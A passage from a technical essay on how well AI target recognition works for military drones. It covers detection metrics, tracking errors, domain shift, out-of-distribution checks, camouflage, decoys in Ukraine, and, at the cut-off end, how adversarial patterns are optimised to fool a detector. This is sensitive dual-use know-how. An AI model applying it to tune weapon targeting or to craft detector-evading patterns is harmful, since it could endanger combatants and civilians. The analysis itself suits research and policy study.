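Engineers usually apply the rule to the target's smaller dimension. Suppose the vehicle is 2.5 m high, which is about 9 pixels in the full image and 3 in the shrunken one. The formula then gives these chances of success:

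| Task | Full image at 1 km | Shrunken image at 1 km | Full image at 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | over 99% | 83% | over 99% |
| Recognition | 62% | 5% | 97% |
| Identification | 26% | 2% | 79% |

A drone can detect objects quite well while being almost unable to identify them. Most of this problem comes from shrinking the image before running the detector. Designers can avoid this by cutting the full image into about six tiles and running the detector on each, if the drone can spare six times the computing. They can also fit a zoom lens, but a lens that makes a vehicle appear six times larger covers only a sixth of the width.

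The percentages are rough because Johnson's observers were people looking at a display, and a trained network might do better or worse. His criteria also ignored the background. Sjaardema and colleagues report that Schmieder and Weathersby found in 1983 that people needed 0.5 cycles for a 50% chance of detection in a plain scene and 2.5 in a cluttered one. The figure for cluttered scenes lowers the chance of detecting the vehicle in the shrunken image from 83% to about 18%.

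Driver-assistance systems recognise pedestrians and trucks every day, but identifying military targets is harder. Schachter points out that military systems generally have to work at much longer range, and against people who do not want to be recognised. A driver-assistance system has to detect a pedestrian ahead, but does not have to determine whether the pedestrian is carrying a rifle.

### Scoring a detector

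Engineers score a detector by comparing its reports with a list of what was really there. *Recall* is the proportion of real targets that it reports, and *precision* is the proportion of its reports that are right. The *false-positive rate* is the proportion of non-targets that it wrongly reports as targets. A low false-positive rate is easy to confuse with high precision, but when targets are rare, most of a detector's reports can be wrong even if its false-positive rate is low.

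Suppose a drone surveys an area containing 10,000 objects, of which 20 are targets. Its detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, so it reports 18 of the targets and about 100 of the other objects. Only 18 of its roughly 118 reports are correct, a precision of about 15%. In a test on 5,000 targets and 5,000 other objects, the same detector would make 4,500 correct reports and 50 false ones, a precision of about 99%. Anyone quoting a precision figure for a weapon therefore needs to say how common targets were in the test.

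A detector also has to put its box in the right place. The usual test is *overlap*, or intersection over union, which is the area the detector's box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. An overlap of 0.5 often counts as a success. A tank with a body 7 m long might measure 9.5 m with its gun pointing forward. If the correct box includes the gun and the detector boxes only the body, the overlap is 7/9.5, or about 0.74.

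*Average precision* combines these measures. The detector gives each report a confidence score, and engineers go through the reports from most to least confident, calculating the precision so far at each correct one. Suppose there are four targets and the detector's four reports, in that order, are right, right, wrong and right. The precision at the three correct reports is 1, 1 and 0.75. The missed target counts as zero, so the average precision is 2.75/4, or about 69%. A stricter version repeats the calculation at ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and averages the results. The box that left out the gun would count as correct at only five of them.

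In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) found that boxes that left out gun barrels lowered some detection scores, though they doubt that this matters in the field. The penalty seems unfair, since a missile aimed at the middle of the box would hit the tank whether or not the box included the barrel. Small errors in a box's position lower the score more when the target is small. If the box around a vehicle 9 pixels long and 3 high is shifted one pixel horizontally and one vertically, the overlap drops to 0.42 and the detection counts as a failure even at the easiest threshold. Some of the low scores on small targets, which were below 10% on the strict measure for targets seen from the air, may therefore overstate how bad the detectors are.

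The same scores can also overstate how well a detector identifies targets. Liezenga and colleagues merged civilian and military vehicles into a single class because they were testing models trained on civilian pictures. A detector therefore got full credit for drawing a perfect box around a family car. They say a human operator would have to judge whether such a vehicle was a threat, a judgment an autonomous weapon would have to make alone.

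### What reaches the planner

A planner usually works from tracks rather than single detections. Each track is a running estimate of one object's position, movement and identity. To build tracks, software has to match the detections in each new image to existing tracks. This is easy with one vehicle on an empty road but hard when several vehicles cross paths.

The simplest method assigns each detection to the track that fits it best. If two vehicles pass close together and the software mismatches their detections, their identities swap, and a label such as "hostile" goes to the wrong vehicle. As *State Estimation* (2026) explains, joint probabilistic data association puts off this choice by updating each track with a weighted sum of all the measurements that might belong to it. *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity* (2026) reports that, in tests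 with laser sensors and small drones, this method cut the average number of swaps from 4.4 to 1.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. When the drones stayed more than 5 m apart, neither method swapped any identities.

Weighting the measurements does not solve every tracking problem. In the simulated drone flights of *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026), detecting the drones was easier than tracking them. The main problem was that the software gave one drone two tracks at the same time, and the weighting did not fix this.

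The US military has a standard way to measure the quality of such a picture. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) compares the tracks on an operator's display with the aircraft actually in the sky. Let $J$ be the number of real aircraft, $J_T$ the number that have at least one track, $N$ the total number of tracks and $N_A$ the number of tracks that belong to a real aircraft. Then

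$$\text{completeness} = \frac{J_T}{J}, \qquad \text{tracks per aircraft} = \frac{N_A}{J_T}, \qquad \text{spurious share} = \frac{N-N_A}{N}.$$

Suppose a system tracking ten aircraft misses one, gives two others a duplicate track each, and adds one track for a flock of birds. Completeness is 90%, there are about 1.2 tracks per tracked aircraft, and 8% of the tracks are spurious. A planner that counts tracks will prepare for twelve aircraft, even though these figures seem respectable. In StarCraft II, the corresponding figures for units in view are 100%, 1 and 0%, excluding hallucinated units.

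The task force also measures how often an object's track number changes and whether the object is identified correctly. Operators attach what they know about an aircraft to its track number, so they may lose that information when the number changes. The measures are still in use, and *Stone Soup* (2025) evaluates aircraft-tracking software with one of them.

### How errors add up in a plan

Suppose a drone swarm is to attack three air-defence launchers and spare two ambulances parked nearby, so its plan depends on identifying all five vehicles correctly. If each identification is 90% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is $0.9^5$, or 59%. With twenty vehicles, it falls to 12%. In the remaining cases, a planner that treats each label as certain would be relying on at least one wrong label.

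But the errors are often not independent. The five vehicles may stand in the same smoke, or the recogniser may never have been trained on overhead images of that type of launcher. If a single cause determines all five results, the chance of getting all five right rises to 90%, but the chance of getting all five wrong also rises, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. A commander might well prefer frequent small mistakes to a rare complete failure, but average accuracy is the same in both cases.

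Engineers working on self-driving cars often model what the car's controller receives as the real world plus an error. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) divides this error into missed objects and inaccurate measurements. According to *PEM* (2023), the error depends on the object's distance, size and material, and on anything blocking the view. These conditions usually last for many images in a row, so the errors do too. In an example from *The missing link* (2021), rain or snow shifts a car's measurements of an oncoming vehicle in image after image, so the car misjudges the vehicle's speed and turns left in front of it.

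Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) suggest that the length of a lapse in detection can matter more than the number of misses. A car following another had fewer collisions as its detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates brought no further gain. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. A weapon following a moving vehicle has a similar problem, because missing the vehicle in one image has little effect, but losing it for several seconds may leave the weapon following something else.

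On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another about a minute later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. The two errors were linked because both jets encountered the same crew and the same equipment faults. If such errors were independent and affected one friendly aircraft in a hundred, the chance of two in a row would be 1 in 10,000. The ship's friend-or-foe system, which sends aircraft a radio challenge and expects a coded reply, had been failing on and off, and the operators on duty did not know. The ship's data link with other forces was also unreliable, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

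Navy investigators judged the decision to fire wrong given all the information available to the captain. Because people made that decision, the case doesn't measure how well AI recognises targets, but it does show that an object can be tracked precisely enough to hit and still be completely misidentified. Others in the fleet had correct information. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an officer with the carrier group noticed friendly "blue tracks" on what the display had earlier shown as a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For several minutes nobody gave an order.

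### Taking another look

A planner that receives only the word "tank" can't distinguish a near-certain identification from a guess. If it receives a probability, it can track how likely each identification is to be right and decide whether to act now or gather more information. For the drone at the hedge, one report of a tank gave a probability of 47%, and a second independent report raised it to 88%. If its commanders require 90%, the drone should plan for at least two more looks after the first report. A third positive report would bring the probability to 98%. But the software reports only 80% of real tanks, so just 51% of them would produce three positive reports in a row, and a drone that gives up at the first negative report would miss the other 49%.

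In the survey of 10,000 objects, checking each of the 118 reported objects again would raise precision from 15% to 94% if the errors were independent, because about 16 of the 18 real targets and only one of the 100 false ones would pass both checks. If half of the false reports came from objects that look like targets every time, such as tractors with a long boom, about 50 false reports would pass again and precision would reach only 24%. The drone needs a different view or a different sensor to remove those.

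Staring for longer from the same place has limited value for another reason. In a version of Johnson's model that includes time, the chance of finding a target after $t$ seconds is

$$P(t) = P_\infty\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the average time needed to find it and $P_\infty$ is the limit that the resolution sets. After three times $\tau$ an observer has already reached 95% of that limit. Raising the limit itself takes more pixels. By flying from 1 km to 500 m, the drone in the earlier example would increase its chance of identifying the vehicle from 26% to 79%.

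At 30 m per second, that approach takes about 17 seconds. A vehicle driving at 36 km/h covers 170 m in that time, so the drone has to keep track of it or risk inspecting a different one. Flying closer also brings the drone within range of more guns. Approaching all 118 reported objects, at 17 seconds each, would take over half an hour, roughly the whole battery life of a small quadcopter, not counting the flights between them.

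A sensible planner therefore prioritizes observations that could change its next action. It can skip an object if no likely result would make it a permissible target. The law and the commander's orders, as well as the planner's calculations, determine how much doubt is acceptable. The planner can also send the image to an operator, but this requires a working radio link and may reveal the drone's position.

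## Where recognition fails: distance, weather and unfamiliar places

Every calculation about taking another look depends on error rates measured beforehand in particular places, weather and light. If the drone operates somewhere else, its real error rates may be very different. Engineers call this *domain shift*, a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use.

An image $x$ and its correct label $y$ come from a joint distribution, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, and any part of that distribution can change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes three kinds of shift. In a *covariate shift*, $p(x)$ changes but the correct label for each image stays the same, as when a model trained on daytime pictures is used at night. In a *label shift*, the mix of labels $p(y)$ changes while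 each kind of object looks the same as before. For example, tanks might become rarer, or a new type of vehicle might arrive. In a *concept shift*, the images stay the same but their correct labels change. If a militia starts driving the same white pickup trucks as local farmers, a picture that used to show a civilian vehicle may now show a military one.

These shifts call for different remedies. If only the proportions change, and somebody knows the new ones, Bayes' rule can correct for them. A concept shift doesn't show in the images, so somebody has to supply the system with that information. A covariate shift wouldn't harm a model that had learned the right label for every possible image, but real models learn from a limited set of images and have to extrapolate to the rest. Even a worn camera mounting can cause a covariate shift, because it vibrates and blurs the picture.

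### Civilian detectors and military scenes

Liezenga and colleagues tested how well detectors trained on civilian pictures work on military scenes. Their images came from STORE, a European Defence Fund project whose partners include research institutes and arms companies such as Rheinmetall and Kongsberg. The test used 3,316 frames from 80 videos, showing 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles. The vehicles included T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled howitzers, and ordinary cars and vans. Only the project's partners have these images, so none of the detectors could have been trained on them.

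The team tested six generations of the YOLO detector and two versions of DETR, a newer design based on the transformer. RT-DETR had the best overall average precision, 29.3% at the looser overlap threshold of 0.5. On the stricter measure, it scored 54.9% on large objects, 25.0% on medium ones and 7.7% on small ones, which cover less than 32 by 32 pixels. No detector reached 10% on small objects seen from the air.

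Distance alone can make almost any vehicle "small" in this sense. The 7 m vehicle in the earlier example, seen from the side at 500 m, covers about 51 by 18 pixels of the full image, a smaller area than 32 by 32. The researchers also fed every detector images of 640 by 640 pixels, so some targets probably lost detail that the cameras had recorded.

The scores are hard to translate into battlefield performance. Strict scoring of boxes that leave out gun barrels makes the detectors look worse than they are, but they also look better because tanks and family cars are merged into one class. The study concludes that training on military images is still crucial, but none of its detectors were trained on them, so it cannot show how much that would help. It is best read as a measure of how well a free detector works on a battlefield when used as downloaded.

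The footage includes snow and rain, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weather, because all the aerial pictures come from Fontevraud in France and all the ground pictures come from Kongsberg in Norway. A difference between the two sets could be due to the viewpoint, the snow or the place.

Simple physics gives a rough idea of what haze does to a camera. One common definition of visibility is the distance $V$ at which contrast falls to 5% of its original value. Because each stretch of air removes the same fraction, the contrast left at distance $R$ is

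$$C(R) = C_0 \times 0.05^{R/V}.$$

With 2 km visibility, which most people would call mist rather than fog, a vehicle keeps about 47% of its contrast at 500 m and about 22% at 1 km. The number of pixels across the vehicle is the same as on a clear day, so the resolution calculations in the previous section don't account for this loss and are too optimistic in mist. Software can increase the contrast, but this also amplifies the camera's noise.

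### Three videos from Ukraine

A classifier's accuracy can vary widely between videos from the same war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) cut 289 images of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine and labelled them by hand according to function, such as military truck or self-propelled artillery. They gave the images to a classifier that matches pictures with written descriptions and had no special training for the task. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third.

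The researchers attribute the difference to video quality. None of the three videos had a result close to the simple average of 71%, and a commander who relied on that average would be far too confident in conditions like those of the second video. The classifier's task was also easier than a weapon's would be, because people had already found each vehicle and cropped the image around it. The videos are public, so they may also have been in the classifier's original training data.

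The test is small, and images from one video often show the same vehicle in the same light. The team mainly wanted a way to find automatically which conditions cause a classifier to fail. Their software groups test images by their surroundings and uses a language model to describe each group, so an engineer might learn, for example, that most errors involve vehicles among trees. The method worked fairly well on pictures of dogs, but on military vehicles the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers do not think it is ready to replace manual checking.

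### Moving a detector to another country

A detector can also lose accuracy in an unfamiliar place, even in good weather, at the same resolution and with nothing concealed. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained four detectors to find cars in aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, and tested them on photographs of Utah. In both sets, one pixel covered 12.5 cm of ground. The detectors' average precision in Utah ranged from 53.1% to 63.2%. When the researchers trained the same detectors on Utah photographs instead, each scored at least 25.7 percentage points higher.

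The New Zealand pictures mostly show cars on orderly town roads, while many of the Utah pictures show off-road vehicles on sand and rock. A person would hardly notice the change. This is fairly strong evidence that place matters by itself, although the vehicles also changed a little.

Results for landmine detection are more encouraging. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) compares 35 versions of nine families of detector on photographs of replica mines lying on the surface. Detectors trained on pictures from Italy were tested on pictures from the United States, where the ground, slopes and camera angles were different. The best average precision was 90.8% on familiar scenes and 79.9% on the American ones, though different detectors achieved the two scores. This loss of 11 points is much smaller than the loss between New Zealand and Utah. However, the best model on the American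 scenes found only 67.5% of the mines, too few to make the ground safe to walk on.

Some of the gap in earlier results came from a labeling error. The original version of the dataset had swapped the labels of the two types of mine in the American pictures, so a detector that named a mine correctly was marked wrong. Fixing the labels raised the average score of the YOLOv8 detectors on those pictures by about 25 points. Low scores on unfamiliar data can therefore reflect bad labels as well as bad recognition, and few researchers recheck a dataset frame by frame as this team did.

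### Radar and the ground around the vehicle

Radar avoids most problems with weather and darkness, but it has its own trouble with unfamiliar places. For more than 25 years, researchers have compared methods on MSTAR, a public American set of radar images of ten military vehicles. The standard test uses training images taken at 17 degrees above the horizontal and test images taken at 15 degrees. Zhou and colleagues report that scores on it are close to the maximum.

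Some of that score may come from the ground around the vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network that identified 99.1% of the MSTAR test images correctly. He then blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. After training on these images, the network named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

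The network must have been using patterns in the ground that happened to appear with each vehicle. Shaya notes that researchers have known about this since 2004, and that nobody outside the original project has the details that might explain it. A network trained on the vehicles alone scored 98.5%, so the vehicle contains enough information by itself. But if the grass also predicts the answer, training on whole images doesn't favor the vehicle over the grass. In one experiment Shaya cites, other researchers swapped the backgrounds of the MSTAR test images, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

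A newer and much larger set of radar images tests changed conditions directly. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place. With training and test images from the same places and angles, the best network reached 96.4%. The results after changing one condition at a time were very uneven:

| What changed between training and testing | Accuracy of the best network |
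|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% |
| The radar's frequency band | 89.2% |
| The radar's polarisation | 84.6% |
| Viewing angle, from 15 to 30 degrees above the horizontal | 63.2% |
| Viewing angle, from 15 to 60 degrees | 21.3% |
| Place, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |

Networks performed well when the radar settings changed but badly when the place changed or the angle changed a lot. Most of the flights were on dry nights with little wind, so bad weather cannot explain the poor results. The 40 vehicle types include several similar cars, which are harder to tell apart than a tank and a truck.

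Shaya also tested his own network in new places. Its accuracy was 96.8% on new images from the training scenes and 22.8% on images from new scenes. When he blacked out everything except a square around the vehicle, accuracy in new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network. But this recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost, so teaching a network to ignore the background is only a small part of the solution. Some ground remained inside the square, and nearby buildings and trees also change the echoes from the vehicle itself by blocking some and adding others.

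### General-purpose models

Large general models still make mistakes with things that people see easily, even though they have trained on far more varied pictures than any military detector, which should help them in unfamiliar places. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Partly hidden objects were a recurring cause.

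The researchers also measured consistency by writing four variants of each question and counting a model as reliable on that question only if it answered every variant correctly on all four tries. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was reliable on 90.2% of the questions about pictures, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 62.4%. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with calculation. Switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its consistency by 42 points on mathematical questions and by 3 on visual ones. Presumably, more reasoning cannot recover a detail that the model missed in the image.

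On the other hand, individual people answered only about 91% of the original questions correctly, so the best models match or beat a person on a single try. The models are also improving quickly. Fable 5.1, the previous version, had a visual consistency of 30.5%. The researchers chose these everyday questions because at least one model had got them wrong.

That choice can greatly affect scores. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that three people had all answered correctly, after removing questions that models already found easy. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of them within three tries, and only 27.5% of those that involved counting. The same model scored 96.8% on a single try in the test by Kelly and colleagues. Neither test measures how often it would misread a photograph of a battlefield. Both show that counting is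 a weakness, which would be a problem for a system reporting how many launchers are parked under trees.

Models of this size also need a data centre or at least a powerful computer. They could help analysts at a headquarters today, but a small drone would have to send them its pictures by radio.

### How much better data and models recover

None of these failures is a law of nature, and several studies measured what it takes to reduce them.

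| Remedy | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on photographs of the new region | Cars in Utah, four detectors | 53–63% | At least 26 points higher |
| Synthetic pictures of the new region | Cars in Utah, YOLOv8 | 62.9% | 75.4% |
| Training on civilian drone pictures | STORE, from the air, medium RT-DETR | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| A larger version of the same detector | STORE, all images, RT-DETR | 27.1% | 29.3% |
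| Pre-training on 180,000 radar images | Radar, new places | 22.8% | 16.8% |

Training on real images from the right place helps most, but synthetic pictures can partly replace them and require less detailed labelling. Fang and colleagues adapted an image generator to both regions, using Utah photographs labelled only for whether they contained a car. They then generated 20,000 pictures of Utah, half of them with cars. To find the cars automatically, they used the generator's attention maps, which show the parts of a picture most closely associated with the word "car". The four detectors gained between 6 and 16 points, at most about two thirds of what real, fully labelled Utah photographs would have added, and less than a quarter for the detector that gained least.

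An army can often get aerial pictures of a region before fighting there, so this approach looks practical. Pictures of an enemy's newest vehicles from the right height and angle would be harder to get.

Extra training data can also reduce accuracy if it comes from the wrong viewpoint. The civilian drone images that improved RT-DETR's detection from the air lowered its score on ground-level images from 26.9% to 18.9%. Shaya found a similar effect with radar. With the total number of training images fixed, a network trained only at 30 degrees identified 71.0% of vehicles seen at 45 degrees, while one trained on images spread over 15, 30 and 60 degrees identified 66.6%. A weapon that has to work from every angle may therefore need many more images, as well as more varied ones. In *ATRNet-STAR*, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training images, so each gain of a few points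 required doubling the collection.

Larger models did modestly better in the STORE test. In new places, the pre-trained radar network did worse than a network first trained on ordinary photographs, although *ATRNet-STAR* reports the opposite order, with both networks scoring below 20%. Greater size and pre-training do not seem to remove the problem in radar. They have helped general models far more, which learn from a much wider range of images.

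Combining several sensors should help if they fail in different conditions. Suppose that mist makes a camera miss 40% of tanks and that a radar misses 20% for unrelated reasons. A system that reports a tank when either sensor detects one would miss only 8%, but it would also report the false alarms of both. Requiring both sensors to agree would remove most of those false alarms but miss 52% of the tanks. Real combinations may do less well. Lekhak and colleagues mention a landmine detector that combined colour and near-infrared pictures and still produced false positives in several test scenes.

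Radar records the timing of each returning wave as well as its strength. Most recognition networks discard the timing, though it can help them in unfamiliar places. In the new-place test, two networks that used it scored 26.1% and 29.7%, while most of the others scored about 20% or less. The highest score, 33.6%, came from a network that ignored the timing but had also learned to outline the vehicle. When the viewing angle changed, the networks that used timing did worse than the best ordinary ones.

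A military that collects and labels its own footage should therefore do much better than the free detectors in the STORE test. It would have to keep collecting and labeling footage as the front moves, the seasons change and new vehicles appear.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A weapon could tolerate many of these errors if it knew when to distrust its own recogniser. The obvious warning sign is low confidence, but on unfamiliar inputs this is unreliable, for a reason built into most classifiers. The network gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

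$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities always add up to 1 over the classes in the list, so none is left for "none of these". Suppose a classifier can choose between tank, truck and tractor. A clear picture of a tank gets raw scores of 6, 2 and 1, which softmax turns into a 98% probability of a tank. A combine harvester, which was not in the training data, gets 3, −1 and −2. Every score is lower because nothing matches well. But softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, which are the same as before, so the harvester also gets a 98% probability of being a tank.

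If the planner treats this as a real probability, it may see no reason to look again.

Shaya's experiments show how such mistakes could arise from an incomplete collection of reference images. He trained a network on 40 types of vehicle seen at 15 degrees, and added images at 60 degrees for only 30 of them. The network then identified just 9.0% of the other ten types correctly at 60 degrees, compared with 22.4% when it was trained without images at that angle for any vehicle. It mistook the ten types for one of the 30 in 89.5% of cases, apparently because it had learned to associate the angle with those 30. It was right about 69% of the time on the 30 types, so a user might well have thought it worked well at that angle. Shaya calls the wrong answers confident, but he reports only which names the network chose, not the probabilities it gave them.

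*Out-of-distribution detection* is a separate check on whether an input resembles the training data. One method uses the raw scores before softmax discards their overall level. It calculates $\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is about 6.0 for the tank and 3.0 for the harvester, and treats low values as a warning. Another trains a second network to compress and rebuild familiar images, because it should then rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Hodge and colleagues explain that a system can respond to a warning by handing the decision to a person, switching to a safe fallback or alerting engineers to collect more data. They want designers to set measurable targets for false alarms and missed warnings instead of just asking for a "robust" detector.

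Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time in familiar conditions and 40% of the time in unfamiliar ones. If 100 of every 1,000 images come from unfamiliar conditions, it will make 105 mistakes. A check that catches 90% of the unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones sets aside 135 images. The remaining 865 include about 49 mistakes, so the error rate falls from 10.5% to 5.6%.

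This improvement depends on most images being familiar. If the drone flies into a region where every image is unfamiliar, the check will set aside 900 of 1,000, and the classifier will still misclassify 60 of the other 100. The drone then has to ask an operator or give up, because the check can detect an unfamiliar scene but can't identify what is in it.

The check also misses mistakes that the classifier makes in familiar settings. A tractor that looks like a tank, in a field much like those in the training images, is not statistically unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 methods for detecting unfamiliar images. The methods performed worse when the training data contained wrong labels, and many could not distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier had got wrong.

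Some warnings that recognition may be unreliable don't require an extra network. A radar aircraft's viewing angle is known, so Shaya suggests comparing it with the angles of the available images of each candidate vehicle and sending the new image to an analyst if the gap is large. The same could be done with distance, time of day or measured visibility. But a drone has no instrument that measures how much the trees and houses below differ from those in its training images.

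## Camouflage, decoys and patterns that mislead recognition

Unfamiliar trees and houses can confuse a drone's detector, but they don't change in response to it, whereas soldiers who learn how the detector works can change what the camera sees. A carmaker whose software misses cyclists in yellow coats can collect pictures of yellow coats and expect the problem to stay solved. An army that trains its drones to find trucks by their outline should expect the enemy to start disguising those outlines.

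This changes what engineers should try to minimise. Let $\theta$ stand for the recogniser's settings and $L$ for the rate at which it makes mistakes. A carmaker wants few mistakes on average over the scenes $x$ that traffic happens to produce:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[L(\theta, x)].$$

An enemy picks a disguise $a$ from the set $A$ of everything that is physically possible, and picks the one that works best:

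$$\min_\theta \; \max_{a \in A} \; L(\theta, a).$$

Suppose one recogniser misses 10% of plain trucks and 60% of striped ones, while another misses 15% of plain trucks and 20% of striped ones. If 1% of the trucks in last month's footage had stripes, the first recogniser would miss 10.5% of all the trucks in it and the second about 15%. But the enemy can paint stripes on every truck next week, and then the first would miss 60% and the second 20%.

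The formula gives a pessimistic estimate, since a real enemy has to guess how the recogniser works and lacks the resources for every disguise. In a study of attacks on military AI, RAND describes the problem similarly, as one side's model designs against the other side's attack decisions, and notes that the combinations are infinite.

In self-play, a program that generates disguises could search for weaknesses in a recogniser, as AlphaStar's exploiters did with the main agents. But both players can only use moves that the simulator contains. Self-play can discover a feint in StarCraft II because the feint consists of ordinary legal moves, but no agent can learn to hide under a cardboard box if the simulator has no boxes. Training can therefore lower the worst case over the disguises the simulator represents, but it guarantees nothing about the rest of $A$.

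In an experiment that Paul Scharre recounts in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, US Marines evaded a system built to detect people. Hauptman (2023) retold the story in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*, for the military news site Task & Purpose. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had built the system, and a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day they tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

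The trial lasted one day and tested an early system trained mostly on people walking. A detector trained on far more varied pictures might well recognise a person doing a somersault. A person hidden in a box is harder to recognise because only the box is visible, although a box moving across a field should itself arouse suspicion.

### Concealment and disguise

Nets, branches and barns cause missed targets, and they also make an empty-looking field weaker evidence that no tanks are there. Suppose the drone at the hedge, whose software detects 80% of tanks, scans a vehicle and doesn't report a tank. The chance that the vehicle is a tank falls from 10% to about 2%. If a net cuts the detection rate to 30%, the chance falls only to 8%. A planner that doesn't account for the net will underestimate the danger by a factor of more than three.

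Better sensors partly offset camouflage. Lenta.ru's *Влияние дронов с ИИ на маскировку в зоне СВО оценили* (2026) relays a Telegram channel's claim that Russian AI drones can find vehicles even under tree cover. A Russian channel's praise for Russian weapons is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible for thin cover because a drone's camera views the ground through different gaps in the leaves as it moves.

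A disguised target stays in plain view but gets the wrong label. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) describes uncrewed Houthi attack boats, some carrying dummies as crew, that passed for the fishing boats common on that coast. Disguise can be worse for the defender than hiding. If radar tracks a boat that the camera cannot see, the mismatch can raise an alarm, but a disguised boat produces a radar track and a matching camera report of "fishing boat". A recogniser could learn to distrust fishing boats, but that would put the people who really fish from them at risk.

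### Decoys in Ukraine

Decoys cause false positives. A Russian drone crew lost sight of a Ukrainian M270 rocket launcher, then thought they had found it among trees in Sumy region. Kyiv Post reports that Russian forces called in a $3 million Iskander-M missile, which hit an inflatable copy, according to a Czech blogger the newspaper cites. The decoy deceived people who saw it through a drone's camera. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* interviewed Victor Talanov, who designed an inflatable launcher of this kind, about a Russian video of a strike on one.

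In January 2026, a Russian drone hit a dummy F-16 fighter at an air base 200 km behind the front, according to Trench Art's *There Are A Bunch Of Fake F-16s Sitting Around In Ukraine* (2026). The drone was sending back video, so people were probably the ones deceived here too. Ukrainian dummies of the Patriot air-defence system deceive analysts over a longer period. A team stays beside each one, moves the fake radar and launchers around, and tends them after a strike. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* says this gives Russian forces false confidence in their assessment. A better image classifier would not necessarily detect this deception, because no single image contains it.

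*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes Russian foam and wooden decoy drones fitted with a Luneburg lens, a device that reflects radar strongly enough to make a cheap drone resemble an armed Shahed. Maurin cites media reports that the decoys made up half of the swarms launched at Ukraine. The radar measures the echo correctly, but its software and crew misidentify the drone.

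There is much less evidence that decoys have fooled a weapon's own recognition software. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that drones with machine vision could lock on to a target but still relied on people to tell targets apart. Maurin, who served at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, would benefit from claiming that decoys fool automated classifiers, but he says he has only proposed this effect and has not observed it.

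*The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* repeats an estimate that three decoys for every real target can raise the enemy's use of munitions by 70% and halve the damage. This is a rule of thumb, not a measurement from Ukraine, but the two figures are roughly consistent. If the enemy could not tell decoys from real targets, a quarter of the shots would hit real targets, and 1.7 times as many shots would do about 43% of the original damage. Halving the damage implies that the enemy picks out real targets slightly better than chance.

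A defender can also reduce the cost of each mistake rather than the number of mistakes. Maurin estimates that a Russian decoy drone costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, so a defender who fires one at every radar contact has less need to distinguish foam decoys from real drones. This works over the defender's own country, where a false positive wastes an interceptor. False positives are more serious for a weapon that attacks vehicles on a road.

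### Patterns that target the network

An adversarial pattern exploits features that a network relies on and people ignore. To make one, an attacker takes a copy of the network, pastes a random pattern onto pictures of vehicles, and calculates how a small change in each colour would alter the network's vehicle score. The attacker changes the colours slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats this thousands of times with random sizes, angles and lighting. With $\delta$ as the pattern, $T$ as the random changes and $s$ as the highest vehicle score in the picture, the aim is

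$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\big[s(x \oplus T(\delta))\big] + \lambda_1 N(\delta) + \lambda_2 V(\delta),$$

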